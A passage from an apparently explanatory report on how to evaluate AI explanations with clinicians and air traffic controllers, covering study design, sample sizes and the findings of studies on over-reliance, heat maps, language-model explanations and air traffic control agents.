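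If one in 100 of the adviser's proposals is faulty, a controller would have to judge about 500 to see five faulty ones, so evaluators will want to include a higher share of faulty ones in the study. But controllers who keep finding faults will check more carefully than they would at work. For the sepsis alert, evaluators would have to add true alerts instead, because most alerts on the ward are false. Nurses might then take every alert more seriously than they usually do.

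Evaluators can partly correct for this by reporting results for right and wrong outputs separately, then weighting them by how common each is in practice. Suppose a fifth of the proposals in a simulation are faulty. Controllers catch 70% of the faulty proposals without explanations and 90% with them, but they also reject more of the sound proposals when given explanations, 5% instead of 2%.

| Per 1,000 proposals | Faulty ones accepted, AI-only | Faulty ones accepted, with explanations | Sound ones rejected, AI-only | Sound ones rejected, with explanations |
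|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the simulation (20% faulty) | 60 | 20 | 16 | 40 |
| At work (1% faulty) | 3 | 1 | 20 | 50 |

In the simulation, the explanations prevent 40 dangerous acceptances but cause 24 needless rejections. At work, they would prevent two and cause about 30. That may still be worthwhile, but controllers should base that decision on the workplace figures in the second row.

The calculation assumes that controllers would be as alert at work as they were in the simulation, which is doubtful. To check, evaluators can add a long session of routine traffic with a single faulty proposal near the end. This design needs more controllers, because each provides only one useful result, but it tests the situation in which over-reliance is most likely.

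Participants' expectations also depend on what evaluators tell them about the AI. Festor and colleagues told doctors that the system had done well on past data but that nobody had tested it prospectively. To establish some trust, they also made sure that the first recommendation every doctor saw was safe. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study in which participants were told the AI was about 76% accurate. Evaluators should give every group the same description of the AI.

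### Who sees which case, and when

A study needs fewer participants if each one works under every condition, because evaluators can compare each person's performance across conditions. But participants improve with practice, get tired and remember cases. In a crossover design, half of them start with the AI alone and half start with the AI and its explanations. They then swap, which balances the effects of practice and fatigue across the two conditions. If the same cases are used before and after the swap, evaluators also leave a washout period of several weeks in between so that participants forget the cases.

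A washout period doesn't make people forget what an explanation has taught them. A nurse who learns from an explanation that ordering antibiotics raises the score will still know it a month later in the AI-only condition. That knowledge will improve her AI-only results and make the explanation look less useful than it was. When an explanation is likely to teach people something lasting, evaluators should assign each participant to only one condition, or at least check whether the first half of the crossover alone gives the same result as the whole.

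Nagendran and colleagues avoided repeating patients by rotating them. Each doctor worked under all four conditions with different patients, while other doctors saw the same patients under other conditions. The researchers also varied the order and used the first four cases for practice. With three conditions, a rotation might look like this:

| | First set of cases | Second set of cases | Third set of cases |
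|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Unaided | AI-only | With explanations |
| Group B | AI-only | With explanations | Unaided |
| Group C | With explanations | Unaided | AI-only |

Each set of cases appears once under each condition, so an unusually hard set can't favour one condition. Participants don't need a washout period to forget the cases, although what they learn from explanations can still carry over.

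A study can also show participants the AI's output first and then the explanation for the same case. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* did this, and when the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.67% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. The method is efficient, but people have already responded to the AI's answer by the time they see the explanation, and they may not want to change their minds again. On a ward, the output and explanation would normally appear together.

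Radiology researchers often have many readers judge the same set of scans, which they call a multi-reader, multi-case design. It suits other professions too, because it shows whether a result depends on a few unusual people or cases. But judgements by the same person tend to be alike, so they provide less information than the same number from different people. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of judgements by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of judgements per person and *r* is the correlation between judgements by the same person.

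Recruiting more nurses is usually better than having each nurse judge more alerts, because judgements by the same nurse tend to be correlated. If that correlation is 0.1, 600 judgements from 15 nurses who each judge 40 alerts are equivalent to about 122 independent judgements, while 600 from 60 nurses who each judge ten alerts are equivalent to about 316. The study also needs enough different alerts to represent the ward's patients. The analysis should allow for differences between nurses and between alerts, usually with a mixed-effects model.

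Treating several responses from the same person as independent makes weak evidence look strong. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh each chose between explanations of a maternal health risk score for three cases. The paper reports that they preferred a hybrid explanation in 30 of 42 responses, and uses a chi-square test to support this finding. The test assumes that all 42 responses are independent, but each clinician gave three of them.

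### Two designs to reuse

The seminar that Stumpf and colleagues organised at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany produced study outlines that other evaluators can adapt. In one, nurses decide which of ten patients should get the only free bed in intensive care. They choose first without the AI, then again after seeing its ranking of the patients by urgency. One group sees only the ranking. A second also sees counterfactuals, which describe what would have made patient B more urgent than patient A. A third sees the ranking and how much each measurement contributed to placing A above B.

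The AI is right in 80% of the decisions, because the seminar participants thought a lower figure might make nurses distrust it more than they would in practice. Evaluators report results separately for the AI's right and wrong rankings. They also record where the nurse's choice falls in the correct ranking, since admitting the second most urgent patient is a smaller mistake than admitting the ninth.

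The other design tests whether explanations help experts correct a model that classifies tumours. The experts review 20 images, three of which the model has misclassified, and a comparison group does the same without explanations. The developers then retrain the model on the corrected labels and see whether it improves. This check is useful because people could enjoy correcting a model without improving it.

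Both designs include the essential AI-only comparison, but neither has a placebo group or a time limit, and the bed-allocation outline does not set the number of decisions. The tumour design also includes only three AI errors. With 15 experts, it would yield 45 judgements of wrong outputs, but all on the same three images. Showing different experts different errors would make the result depend less on those three images.

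### From vignettes to live work

Evaluators can test an explanation with written cases (vignettes), in a simulator, alongside live work or in live work itself. Each setting has its own drawbacks and leaves some things untested.

| Setting | Main cost | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | Under an hour per participant and a laptop | Whether the explanation changes decisions when everything else stays the same | Interruptions, and how the patient responds to treatment |
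| Simulator | About an hour per participant, plus a facility and staff | Whether people notice and use the explanation during realistic work | Real consequences, and habits that develop over months |
| Silent running | Installation and weeks of data | How often the system errs and whether its explanations are faithful on current data | How staff would act on the output |
| Live trial | Months of work, safety monitoring and many patients or flights | What happens in practice | Rare errors, unless the trial is very large |

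Vignettes are the easiest way to run several conditions. The doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' study made 16 pairs of prescriptions in about 45 minutes, and some took part by video call. But they couldn't prescribe a dose, watch the patient's blood pressure and then adjust the dose, as doctors do in intensive care.

Festor and colleagues recreated more of the job. Doctors entered a room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse, and examined six patients each. In some cases, the nurse tried to talk the doctor into changing a decision about an unsafe recommendation, which would be hard to reproduce in a written case. A drawback of the realistic setup was that the eye-tracking equipment produced usable data for only 19 of the 38 doctors. The doctors also faced no time pressure, which a study of the sepsis alert or the adviser would need to add.

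In silent running, also called shadow mode, the software processes live data but nobody uses its output to make decisions. Evaluators can count real errors, repeat their deletion tests on current patients and collect cases for later simulations. They could also study users by seating an off-duty controller at a second screen and asking how she would respond to each proposal. A hospital would need to decide in advance what to do if the system flags a patient whom the staff seem to have missed.

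Live trials are necessary because success in the earlier stages doesn't guarantee safety. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data and then made patients' outcomes worse in real use. In a live comparison, a hospital should usually assign whole wards to either the AI alone or the AI with explanations. If it assigned individual alerts instead, the same nurse would see both versions and apply what she learned from one to the other.

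DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline by Vasey and colleagues, covers the first small live studies, which come between silent running and large trials. It lists 27 items that researchers should report, 17 of them specific to AI. Contributors included 151 experts from 18 countries. The guideline treats the system's users as study participants, alongside patients. Researchers should report how they recruited and trained the users, how quickly the users learned, and when and why they disagreed with the AI. Researchers may change the system during the study if they report each change and its effects.

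DECIDE-AI leaves out interpretability and trust because the experts consulted knew of no generally accepted way to measure either. It also makes comparison groups optional, since small studies can rarely show which version works better. Both choices are reasonable for a first check that a system is safe to use on a ward, but a hospital could report every item and learn nothing about the system's explanations. It should therefore also record the exact content of each explanation, how often staff opened it and what they did next. To claim that the explanations helped, it needs a comparison with staff who used the AI without them, either in a simulation or on other wards.

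Vasey and colleagues warn that following the guideline doesn't make a study good. Reviewers also use the guideline to appraise studies, although some fields have few to appraise. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* counted how many of the AI-specific items each study covered, but found only six eligible studies among 5,987 citations.

### Who counts as an expert?

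Students and online volunteers cost less to recruit than nurses or controllers, but explanations may affect them differently. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment on skin diagnosis in which explanations made lay people more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians the most and did not significantly help experts. A test with students could therefore overstate both the benefits and the dangers of an explanation for experienced staff.

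Students are still useful for checking that the instructions make sense and the software records everything. They are also the right participants if trainees will use the system. Otherwise, evaluators should save their main questions for people who do the job.

Job titles alone aren't enough to identify the professionals who use an explanation. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) develops explanations for model predictive control, a technique for running industrial plants and other equipment. The controller forecasts what will happen and acts before a limit is reached. For example, it might start cooling a greenhouse at 22°C because the forecast sunshine would otherwise push the temperature to 28°C, above a limit of 25°C. Operators may find this puzzling because the temperature is still below the limit.

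Seven people, whom Naagarajan and colleagues call experts, rated the explanations for a greenhouse, a building and a chemical process. Four were control engineers, one was a mathematician and two were psychologists. Average ratings ranged from 3.08 out of 5 for usefulness to 3.43 for clarity. When asked which explanation would better support their decisions in a live control room, they preferred the new method to SHAP in 67% of comparisons and to LIME, another feature-importance method, in 62%.

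The engineers could judge whether an explanation matched the controller's calculations, and the psychologists could judge whether it was easy to follow. But to answer the question about the control room, they had to imagine a job that, judging from the paper, none of them did, so their answers are weak evidence about what would help a plant operator.

The raters also disagreed with one another. Naagarajan and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for more than two raters, and found 0.26 for clarity and only 0.12 for accuracy. They regard this as normal for people from different fields and rely more on the direct comparisons between methods. That is a fair defence of the clarity ratings, since people can reasonably differ over what is clear. But the forecast sunshine either caused the cooling or did not, so the low agreement on accuracy suggests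 that some raters could not tell whether it did.

In a study of decisions, the experts should be people who have recently made those decisions at work. Both intensive care studies required doctors to have worked in intensive care within the past six months. For a study of the adviser, evaluators could require participants to have a current licence and recent experience with similar traffic. Evaluators can also ask engineers to check whether the explanations are faithful, but should report those results separately.

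### How many people?

Several of the studies described earlier had about 15 participants. If none of 15 randomly chosen nurses makes a serious error with a new display, the hospital still can't conclude that the display is safe. The result rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 18%. If 18% of all nurses would make such an error, a random sample of 15 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

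If none of *n* users made an error, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3 ÷ *n* for larger samples.

| Users without a serious error | Highest error rate compatible with the result (95% one-sided bound) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one error among 15 users, the limit is about 28%. A hospital that wanted a limit of 5% would need 93 users instead of 59 if one of them made an error. It can't reach 299 by having 15 nurses judge 20 alerts each, because one nurse who misunderstands the display may get many of them wrong. The figures also apply only if the participants are typical, and volunteers may be more interested in AI than their colleagues.

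Comparing two groups also takes many people, and the number of wrong outputs usually determines how many. Suppose evaluators expect an explanation to raise the share of false alerts that nurses dismiss from 50% to 70%. They need about 90 independent judgements of false alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each nurse judges four false alerts and the correlation is again 0.1, they need about 30 nurses per group, or 90 for a study with three conditions. To detect a rise from 50% to 55%, they would need about 500 nurses per group.

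Few hospitals can recruit enough nurses for a reliable comparison between groups. With ten nurses per group, a comparison would probably miss even a useful improvement, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the explanation made no difference. The hospital would learn more from the same 20 nurses in a formative evaluation, which looks for problems while the designers can still fix them. The nurses could think aloud as they work through difficult alerts, and the evaluators could ask what they understood and why they acted as they did.

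Small samples are good at finding common problems. If 30% of nurses would misread a display, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the first five tested will do so. An evaluator who watches a nurse misread it may also learn the cause, which an error rate would not reveal.

A small study can also be enough to reject a design. Six of the 15 participants in Haas and colleagues' study at first mistook three counterfactuals for one patient's results over time. By the same kind of calculation, at least 19% of similar clinicians would probably make the same mistake. A hospital doesn't need a larger trial to decide that the display should change, but it would need far more than 15 participants to show that the mistake had become rare after the change.

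## What have studies with clinicians found?

Clinicians have sometimes been slightly more accurate when they saw an explanation with the AI's output than when they saw the output alone, but often the explanation made no measurable difference. There is little evidence that explanations help clinicians notice when the AI is wrong.

### A small gain in diagnosing skin cancer

The clearest benefit comes from dermatology. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 magnified images each, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles. In the first session, each image came with the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, the dermatologists saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation. The researchers did not tell them the images were the same.

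The explanation used the dermatologists' own terms to name the visual features they look for when telling melanomas from moles, and it outlined where on the lesion the AI had found them. The developers trained the AI on features that dermatologists had marked by hand, and they displayed only the explanation it was most confident about. However, the AI produces its diagnosis and its features as two separate outputs, so a named feature may not be the reason for the diagnosis.

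The dermatologists' average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9% when they used the AI without explanations to 82.7% with them. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (P = 0.013), but it amounts to only one more correct diagnosis in about 36 images. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and did not change for 22.

The AI's diagnosis was present in both sessions, so the study separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of the diagnosis. However, everyone saw the explanations in the second session, so their effect can't be separated from that of session order. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors rarely remember medical images for weeks, but the dermatologists could also have improved through practice with the AI or been more careful the second time. A crossover design would have balanced out these effects.

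The gain might also mean only that the dermatologists agreed with the AI more often. Figures from the 25 who took part on site, who made 400 diagnoses in each session, allow a rough check. In the second session, they agreed with the AI 13 more times and gave about nine more correct diagnoses. There were only two possible diagnoses, so if the AI gave the same answers both times, they must have agreed with it about 11 more times when it was right and two more times when it was wrong. Most of the extra agreement was therefore with correct answers, although the improvement in this smaller group was not statistically significant.

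The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes and counted fixations (brief pauses of the gaze on one spot) as a sign of mental effort. With the AI's diagnosis alone, dermatologists made an average of 14.2 fixations per image when they agreed with it and 19.6 when they disagreed. In the session with explanations, both averages rose, to 16.7 and 22.7. The extra fixations could mean that dermatologists were checking the explanation, or only that there was more on the screen to look at.

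### When the AI's answer does most of the work

Few studies of explanations are this large. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies and rated only eight as having a low risk of bias, partly because the samples were small, with a median of ten clinicians. In 21 of the studies, researchers collected clinicians' opinions of the explanations without measuring whether their decisions changed.

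The review also counts successes too loosely. It lists 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions and reports a benefit in 23 of them. But it accepted comparisons with clinicians who had no AI, where the benefit may have come from the AI's answer rather than its explanation. One of the 23 is a study of neurosurgeons in which the explanation made no significant difference.

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) gave 35 neurosurgeons a set of 25 brain scans. For each scan, the surgeons judged whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. They answered first alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing a heat map of the regions that had influenced that answer.

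The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with the AI's answer, a statistically significant increase (P = 0.002). Adding the heat map brought it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant (P = 0.35).

The individual decisions show what the heat map did when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

| | Surgeon wrong, alone | Surgeon wrong, with the AI's answer | Surgeon wrong, with the heat map too |
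|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (670 decisions) | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| AI wrong (89 decisions) | 39 | 47 | 46 |

The AI's answer led surgeons to correct 36 errors and make eight new ones. The heat map then changed only 13 decisions, improving nine and worsening four. When the AI was wrong, surgeons who saw the heat map corrected three errors and made two new ones. There was plenty of room for improvement, since surgeons who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's would have been right about 95% of the time.

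Jin and colleagues attribute the result to the heat map showing which parts of the scan influenced the AI's answer, but not what the AI had found there or why that suggested one grade over the other. A plausible map also did not guarantee a correct answer. When the surgeons rated how closely each map matched their own judgement, they gave one map an average of 3.1 out of 10 although the AI was right, and another 6.7 although the AI was wrong. The researchers had chosen the most faithful of 16 heat-map methods, but that method may still not have been very faithful, because all 16 methods in the test of multi-modal scans described earlier failed on faithfulness.

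The surgeons had also answered twice before they saw the heat map, which may have limited its effect. But the prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, which showed the AI's suggestion and its explanation together, had a similar result.

### When the AI is wrong

An explanation that doesn't improve average accuracy could still be useful if it exposed the AI's worst mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in 2022 and early 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

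The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the AI's predictions either alone or with heat maps. Each clinician saw three predictions from an ordinary model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says the heat maps made this error visible because they highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

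Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps reduced the loss by about two points, but this reduction was not statistically significant.

The only planned difference between the groups was the heat map, so this is a cleaner test of explanations than the dermatology or neurosurgery study. Heat maps could still help against bias, since the margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. A highlighted collarbone is a useful warning only to people who know what the colours mean and realise that this area gives no good evidence of pneumonia.

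Other experiments give little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard. Ud Din and colleagues describe one from 2023 in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, even though the researchers had designed the explanations by hand. In the intensive care simulator, eye tracking showed that doctors looked at the explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. In a 2025 study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations made them less accurate than the simplest version of the AI's output.

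Only six of the 51 imaging studies in the review explicitly tested whether explanations protect against wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both positive results came from small studies led by Federico Cabitza, a researcher on medical decision-making, that used displays designed to make doctors deliberate. In one, ten doctors saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 doctors saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. These designs deserve larger trials, but the samples are too small to show that the approach works in general.

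Many studies could not have detected clinicians following incorrect AI advice. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports improved accuracy, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can give reasons in sentences, which might be less vague than heat maps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The other three had help from GPT-4, a much older model than those available when the study appeared. It gave one group a single diagnosis, another group five possible diagnoses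 with a short justification for each, and the third group step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, 9.7 points higher than those shown the list of five, and 7.2 points higher than those shown the single diagnosis (P = 0.040). The last comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the explanation, although some of the single diagnoses also came with a brief justification.

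The model's diagnoses changed along with its explanations. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. This difference could account for up to five of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the model was right, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. When they kept only the cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. They note that this second check removes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. A better design would have given every group the same diagnoses and varied only the text around them.

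The researchers suggest that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to spot the model's errors, but their data support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists shown the list gave the model's wrong first choice as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was correct. The figure was 30% with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% with the single diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have done less harm than the list, without making radiologists any better at rejecting wrong answers than they were with the single diagnosis, which came with hardly any explanation.

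The list's poor performance is surprising because doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look like a complete set, so people stop thinking of others.

Trials of language models usually compare doctors who have the model with doctors who don't, so they don't show whether the model's explanations help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one such trial, in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and describes the overall evidence as mixed.

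### What clinicians prefer and what helps them

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, which of three types of AI explanation they liked best. Each clinician reviewed ten real patients with COVID-19, for whom AI had predicted either admission to hospital or care at home. For each patient, they saw a SHAP chart, a decision tree, and a Bayesian network (a model that links factors by their probabilities).

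The clinicians chose the SHAP chart as the most suitable explanation in 58% of cases. Infectious disease specialists preferred it in 72%. Emergency doctors were more divided, choosing it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. One liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use.

The researchers deliberately chose cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, yet the clinicians agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Ud Din and colleagues cite this figure as the rate of agreement with wrong predictions, but it covers right and wrong ones together. It is still worrying because the ten clinicians agreed with the prediction in 86 of their 100 judgements. At most 50 of those predictions were right, so the clinicians accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

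No group saw the predictions alone, so this result does not show that the explanations caused over-reliance. Clinicians also saw the correct predictions first, which may have encouraged them to trust the later ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, although either decision would have been reasonable for some of these patients.

The study also can't show whether the favourite explanation was the most useful. The clinicians said whether they agreed with a prediction only after seeing all three explanations, so it's unclear which one influenced them. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the chart's simplicity might encourage over-reliance and that the tree might prompt more careful thought. To test this, they would need to show each explanation to a different group and compare the decisions.

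The language-model experiment did compare decisions in this way, and its results suggest that clinicians' opinions are a poor guide to which output improves accuracy. Radiologists rated the three kinds of output as similarly helpful, but those who saw step-by-step reasoning were much more accurate than those who saw the list of five. Clinicians can also overestimate how well they understand the AI's output, as 27 ophthalmologists often did in one of the eight studies at low risk of bias.

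Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of counterfactual images as the most rigorous in their review. Its 118 participants found these images more satisfying and easier to understand than heat maps, and trusted them more. But the participants were not medical experts, so their preferences are weak evidence of what radiologists would prefer, let alone of whether the images would improve diagnosis.

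### Why the results differ

Four of the comparisons that measured accuracy with and without an explanation can be set side by side:

| Study | Explanation | Gain over the AI's output alone | What else could account for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Named skin features with outlines | 2.8 points | Everyone saw explanations second |
| Jin and colleagues | Heat map | 0.8 points, not significant | Surgeons had already answered twice |
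| Jabbour and colleagues | Heat map | 1.5 points with the ordinary model; 2.3 with biased models, not significant | Chance |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning | 7.2 points | The model was also right more often |

Differences in the design of the explanations probably account for part of the variation. The two larger gains came from explanations that described what the AI had found, while heat maps only highlight the parts of the image that influenced its output. Studies of prostate scans are consistent with this. Ten radiologists rated heat maps and similar methods poorly, but seven who used explanations based on clinical concepts reported better understanding and scored the scans more accurately. These were separate studies with different designs, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason for the different results.

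The amount of information also seems to matter. An earlier dermatology study by Chanda's group used similar explanations and found no significant gain in accuracy. Dermatologists in that study saw every feature the AI had detected, including uncertain ones, and also rated their confidence and trust. The later version removed the uncertain features and the extra questions, and used a more accurate AI. Any of these changes could explain the different result.

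Findings conflict on whether clinicians' expertise affects how much they benefit from explanations. In the 2025 dermatology study, years of experience had no relation to how much people gained from explanations. In the earlier dermatology study, dermatologists who were more involved in examining magnified images gained more. Among the neurosurgeons, residents and fellows benefited most from the AI, but mainly because of its answers rather than its explanations. In Pavia, the more experienced clinicians agreed with the AI more often, the opposite of what one might expect if experience helped people resist wrong advice. The study had only ten clinicians, so this could easily be chance.

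Explanations should be most valuable in difficult cases, but few of these studies can show whether they are. Spitzer and colleagues found a similar pattern in easier and harder cases. In the Pavia study, the wrong predictions seemed to involve the patients who were hardest to classify. If the AI tends to fail on the same patients that puzzle doctors, the doctors will have the least knowledge to check its explanations against when it is wrong.

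The model's accuracy may matter more than any of these. When people mostly agree with an AI, their accuracy moves towards the AI's. The neurosurgeons started below the AI's 88% and ended almost level with it, while clinicians who used the biased models became less accurate than they were unaided. An explanation that only makes people agree more often will therefore look helpful when the model is accurate and harmful when it isn't.

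This makes it risky to apply the favourable results to the sepsis alert. The AI was right in roughly 75% to 88% of cases in the dermatology, neurosurgery and language-model studies, whereas most sepsis alerts are false. An explanation that persuaded nurses to accept more alerts would mostly lead to more unnecessary examinations.

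## What have studies with air traffic controllers, pilots and other operators found?

Controllers and ship's officers have generally liked the explanations researchers showed them, and in one experiment a heat map reduced controllers' mental workload. Few studies tested how operators respond to wrong advice. In the clearest test, six of eight airline pilots followed a poor recommendation that came with colour-coded reasons, while only one of eight pilots without AI made the same choice.

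### A heat map over the radar picture

The closest real equivalent to the conflict-resolution adviser is a tool that Cartocci and colleagues tested in a simulator in Toulouse. It generates many sets of flight paths, keeps the better ones and recombines them. It scores each set by how long any conflicts last, how far the aircraft have to fly and how many turns the controller has to order.

Every participant used two versions of the software. The AI-only version, which had no explanation, showed the best solution and the instructions to give, in order. The other version added a heat map of the paths the software had explored. Areas were green if an aircraft there would stay more than seven nautical miles from the others, and red if not. A controller could see, for example, that an aircraft could safely turn left but not continue straight ahead.

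The map comes from the software's own search, which counts in favour of its faithfulness. But it shows only which paths are safe, not why the software selected one safe path over another.

The 11 experts were seven instructors and four former controllers, with an average of 15 years' operational experience. The ten students had almost finished their training. All wore a headset with eight EEG electrodes. The researchers estimated workload by dividing the strength of theta waves at the front of the head, which tend to increase with mental effort, by the strength of alpha waves further back, which tend to decrease. They analysed one scenario per version, after a warm-up, and varied the order of the versions.

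| Measure | Effect of the heat map | Effect of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (EEG) | Lower with the map (P = 0.034), 1.6% of the variation | None detected |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher with the map (P = 0.048), 7% of the variation | Higher among students (P = 0.002), 25% of the variation |
| Expected benefit to their work | None detected | Higher among students (P < 0.001), 37% of the variation |

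The 1.6% figure understates the heat map's effect on workload, because most of the variation was between people. The heat map accounted for about 22% of the variation within the same person. However, both P values for the heat map are only just below 0.05, and the researchers tested four outcomes, so neither effect would survive a standard correction for multiple tests.

The questionnaires did not show that the map affected experts and students differently. However, a test with 21 people could easily miss such a difference, and the interviews suggest there was one. Students liked the map's clarity, while experts ultimately favoured the version without an explanation and warned that the map could clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants thought the map would be more useful for training and planning than for live traffic.

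Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such displays could lead to "fewer errors and quicker decision-making", but their experiment can't support this because they did not measure speed, accuracy or errors. They also did not include deliberately wrong advice. The controllers' workload might have fallen because they understood the solution sooner or because they checked it less. Some participants, especially students, began to doubt their own solutions when the software proposed something else. The study did not record which solution was right, so it can't show whether this doubt was good or bad.

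### Earlier European projects

The heat-map experiment was part of ARTIMATION, one of several projects on explainable AI within SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management. Another project, MAHALO, is useful mainly for its design. As *Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes, 35 working controllers in two countries first resolved conflicts on their own, and the researchers trained the software on those solutions. The software then gave advice in the controller's own style, in the average style of the group, or according to a calculated optimum. The researchers also varied the display, using a basic version, a more detailed diagram, or the diagram with text.

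Controllers may accept advice because the explanation is good or because they would have done the same anyway. Varying both the style of the advice and the display helps separate these reasons. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, lists acceptance, agreement and workload among the outcomes. Agreement is a risky measure for personalised advice because a system that copies a controller's habits may also copy their mistakes. A future study could test this by including faulty advice in each controller's own style.

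TAPAS, a third project, tested explanations with controllers for a week, for resolving conflicts and for planning traffic flows. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *TAPAS* reports that controllers need a deeper understanding of the AI's solutions than people in less safety-critical work. CORDIS describes "impressive user acceptance", based on observation and feedback. It also quotes a project member who thinks that exhaustive explanations eventually become too complex to add value, and that users "simply have to trust the underlying logic". If so, an organisation needs separate evidence that the logic deserves their trust, because users' acceptance does not show that it does.

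### Seeing an agent's mistakes

Project Bluebird, a British research project, has studied what controllers think of AI agents and how well the agents control traffic. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, controllers thought aloud while watching two agents, Hawk and Falcon, handle simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for efficient plans for many aircraft at once.

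The circles on the display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as limiting what a selected aircraft could safely do. The circles showed the controllers that Hawk was too cautious. It had marked one aircraft as relevant because of a faster one behind, but the faster aircraft was only 12 knots faster and would gain just one nautical mile every five minutes, so the controllers saw no real risk. Without the circles, they might have noticed that Hawk's instructions were odd but not known why.

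Even with the circles, controllers could not understand why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance, so there was no longer-term plan to display.

Falcon's display included complete plans, but one controller said there was "a lot to interpret". Falcon first looks for the most efficient path for an arriving aircraft. It then identifies the aircraft that affect this path and the aircraft that affect those, and adjusts all the plans together. A controller might therefore have to follow the plans of several other aircraft to judge a single turn.

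Seeing more of the agents' reasoning sometimes reduced controllers' trust. One controller described becoming more negative each time an agent failed to act early on a pair of aircraft. The paper concludes that controllers may distrust an agent that is both transparent and safe if its work falls short of their professional standards. An evaluator who measured success by trust would give the display a lower rating for this, even though it had helped controllers find real weaknesses in the agents.

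These findings are preliminary. The paper doesn't report how many controllers took part, and the study had no comparison group of controllers who watched the agents without the display. The controllers didn't have to control traffic at the same time, so it is unclear whether they would have noticed the same faults at work.

Other evidence suggests that the controllers were right to be critical. For *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the practical exam from a five-month basic course for trainees at NATS, a British air traffic control company. The course follows requirements set by the national regulator. Instructors watched each agent complete three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen. They graded its safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale and explained each grade. A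 certified assessor then used the instructors' reports to decide whether each competency was satisfactory.

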